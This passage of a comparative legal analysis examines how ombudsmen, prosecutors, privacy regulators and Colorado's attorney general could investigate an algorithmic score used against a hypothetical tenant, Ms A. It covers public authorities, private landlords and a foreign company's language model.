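| Regime | Who may ask | Trigger | Private supplier reached? | Documents | Testing | Source code | Secrecy rule | Sanction | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Data Protection Commission | Complaint or own initiative | Yes | Whatever its task requires | Yes, through an audit | If its task requires it | Trade secrets are not exempt | Fines: city up to €1 million; company up to €20 million or 4% of turnover | Yes |
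| England | Local government ombudsman | Usually a complaint | Yes | Anything relevant | No express power | As a document | Same limits as in the High Court | Punishment for contempt | Yes |
| Australia | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Complaint or own initiative | Yes, by formal notice | Anything relevant | Unclear | As a record | Trade secrecy alone is no excuse | Criminal offence with a small fine | Yes |
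| Canada (Ontario) | Ontario Ombudsman | Complaint or own initiative | Its staff, as witnesses | From the city | No express power | If the city has it | Same privileges as court witnesses | Up to C$500 or three months in prison | Yes |
| Brazil | Public prosecutor | Signs of harm to a group | Yes | Anything relevant | No express power; data protection authority may audit after a secrecy refusal | As technical data | Only secrecy imposed by law; a judge can then obtain the material | One to three years in prison and a fine | Yes |
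| Colorado | Attorney general | Reasonable cause to suspect a violation | Yes | By subpoena | No express power | As a record, if a court agrees | The Act's exception covers disclosure to consumers | Court order; up to $20,000 for each violation of the Act | From 1 January 2027 |

In Ms A's case, independent bodies rely mainly on general powers of investigation to obtain an explanation. Most of these powers come from laws on ombudsmen, prosecutors and consumer protection that legislators wrote without algorithms in mind. In December 2026, the two statutes about automated systems, the EU's AI Act and Colorado's, add almost nothing for her. A country without an AI law could therefore improve its position quickly by adding a right to test software to its ombudsman's existing powers.

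Without that right, an ombudsman could still measure the gap in results between foreign-born and other tenants from records alone, but would have to rerun Ms A's file with a different country of birth to find out whether that decided her result.

The requirement for opening an investigation can also block it. Colorado's attorney general needs reasonable cause before demanding records, but evidence that a score discriminates may appear only in those records. Complaints from several tenants might provide reasonable cause, but a body that can investigate on its own initiative does not have to wait for them.

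The penalties vary so much that they are a poor guide to how easily each body could get an answer. Ombudsmen backed only by small fines need quick access to a judge, who can keep adding penalties until the company complies.

None of the six bodies can directly award Ms A her benefit. The ombudsmen can recommend restoring it, and a prosecutor can ask a court to order it. In Australia and Colorado, she would do better to use the appeal or hearing straight away while another body investigates the software. On paper, Ireland gives one body, the Data Protection Commission, the fullest access to the score, but the Commission would not decide whether she qualifies for help with her rent.

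### If a private landlord decides

Suppose a private landlord buys a score that predicts whether tenants will pay, and refuses to renew Ms A's lease because her score is bad. The three ombudsmen in the table could no longer investigate, because they supervise public bodies. England has legislated for an ombudsman for private landlords, but the government does not expect landlords to have to join until 2028. In court, Ms A also could not expect from the landlord what she could expect from a public authority, such as the duty of candour.

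Data protection authorities could still act in most of these countries. In Ireland and England, their powers would barely change, and the landlord would face the ordinary maximum fine. Brazil's authority cannot fine public bodies but could fine the landlord. In Ontario, the federal Privacy Commissioner would investigate under PIPEDA and could then ask the Federal Court for an order. Australia's regulator would have the least power, since the country's privacy law has long exempted most businesses with a turnover of A$3 million or less, which includes nearly all private landlords.

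Equality bodies and human rights tribunals would become more important, because discrimination law covers private housing in all six places. The AI Act would help them less, because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not tenant selection. An Irish body could therefore request a technical test only if the landlord's score counted as an assessment of creditworthiness.

The result would be the opposite in Colorado. The Act there covers residential leases, a commercial landlord is plainly doing business in the state, and a score that predicts unpaid rent is not a fraud control. From January 2027 the landlord would have to explain the score's role, and the attorney general could pursue both the landlord and the company. In a discrimination case, a court would divide the fault between them. The Act also cancels contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

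The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) goes further. It would require a landlord who bases a decision on a risk score to tell the tenant the score and the data behind it. A deployer could withhold trade secrets, but it would be in breach if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for the software's influence, so a landlord could not defend itself by saying that nobody understands the model.

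One example in the August draft closely resembles Ms A's situation. A property company refuses to renew a lease because its software predicts that the tenant will not pay, although the tenant has always paid on time and the data are correct. The company must then check the software and, if it cannot correct a fault, decide again from the tenant's own evidence. Because the tenant could lose her home, the rules presume that such a review is commercially reasonable. Where possible, the refusal does not take effect until the review is over.

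This is better protection than Ms A would get against a public authority in Colorado, but the landlord would be checking its own software. No outside body would take part unless the attorney general opened a case. The department revised the draft on 6 October, so the final rules may differ.

### If a foreign company's language model produces the score

Now suppose the city pastes Ms A's file into a general-purpose language model and asks for a fraud score from 0 to 100. A company in another country runs the model and has never heard of the city's benefit scheme.

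The city would become the main source of evidence, because it wrote the instructions and received the answer. It can hand over both without the company's help, unless a caseworker typed the request into an ordinary chat window and kept no record.

Getting anything from the company would be harder. A body can have legal authority over a foreign company and still be unable to enforce it. In 2021, Canadian privacy commissioners found that the American company Clearview AI had broken the law by collecting pictures of people's faces from the internet. Clearview denied that Canadian law applied to it. The federal commissioner could only make recommendations, but British Columbia's commissioner issued an order, which the province's supreme court upheld in December 2024. Even after a court upholds an order, a company without staff or property in the country can be slow to comply.

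The EU has better tools for this if the city uses a scoring assistant built on the model, because the AI Office can question the company itself or help the national regulator. EU and UK data protection law also require the city's contract with a company that processes data for it to allow audits, though a small city may struggle to use that right against a very large supplier.

Colorado can subpoena people "in this state or elsewhere". According to Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 6-1-108*, a company that keeps its records outside the state must bring them to Colorado or pay for officials to examine them where they are. A company based abroad could still force the attorney general to seek help from a foreign court.

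The company might also have few duties under Colorado's Act. A chatbot falls outside the Act if its terms of use prohibit using it for consequential decisions and nobody has configured or intended it for them. That exception would not apply if a landlord set the chatbot up to score tenants, so the landlord would still be a deployer. But the company owes documentation only if someone marketed, configured or licensed the model for such decisions, and it could argue that the landlord's unauthorised use does not count. If that argument succeeded, the landlord would have to explain a model about which it had received no information.

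The August draft would partly fill this gap by requiring software firms that build products on someone else's language model to obtain the original developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on. A landlord who uses the chatbot directly would have no such firm to ask.

Testing, however, could become easier, because anyone with an account can use many general-purpose models, whereas a small company's fraud model runs only on that company's computers. An ombudsman who had the city's instructions could run test files without a special legal power or the company's co-operation. The ombudsman should first remove Ms A's name and other identifying details, and would need the version of the model that the city used, which the company may have withdrawn since March.
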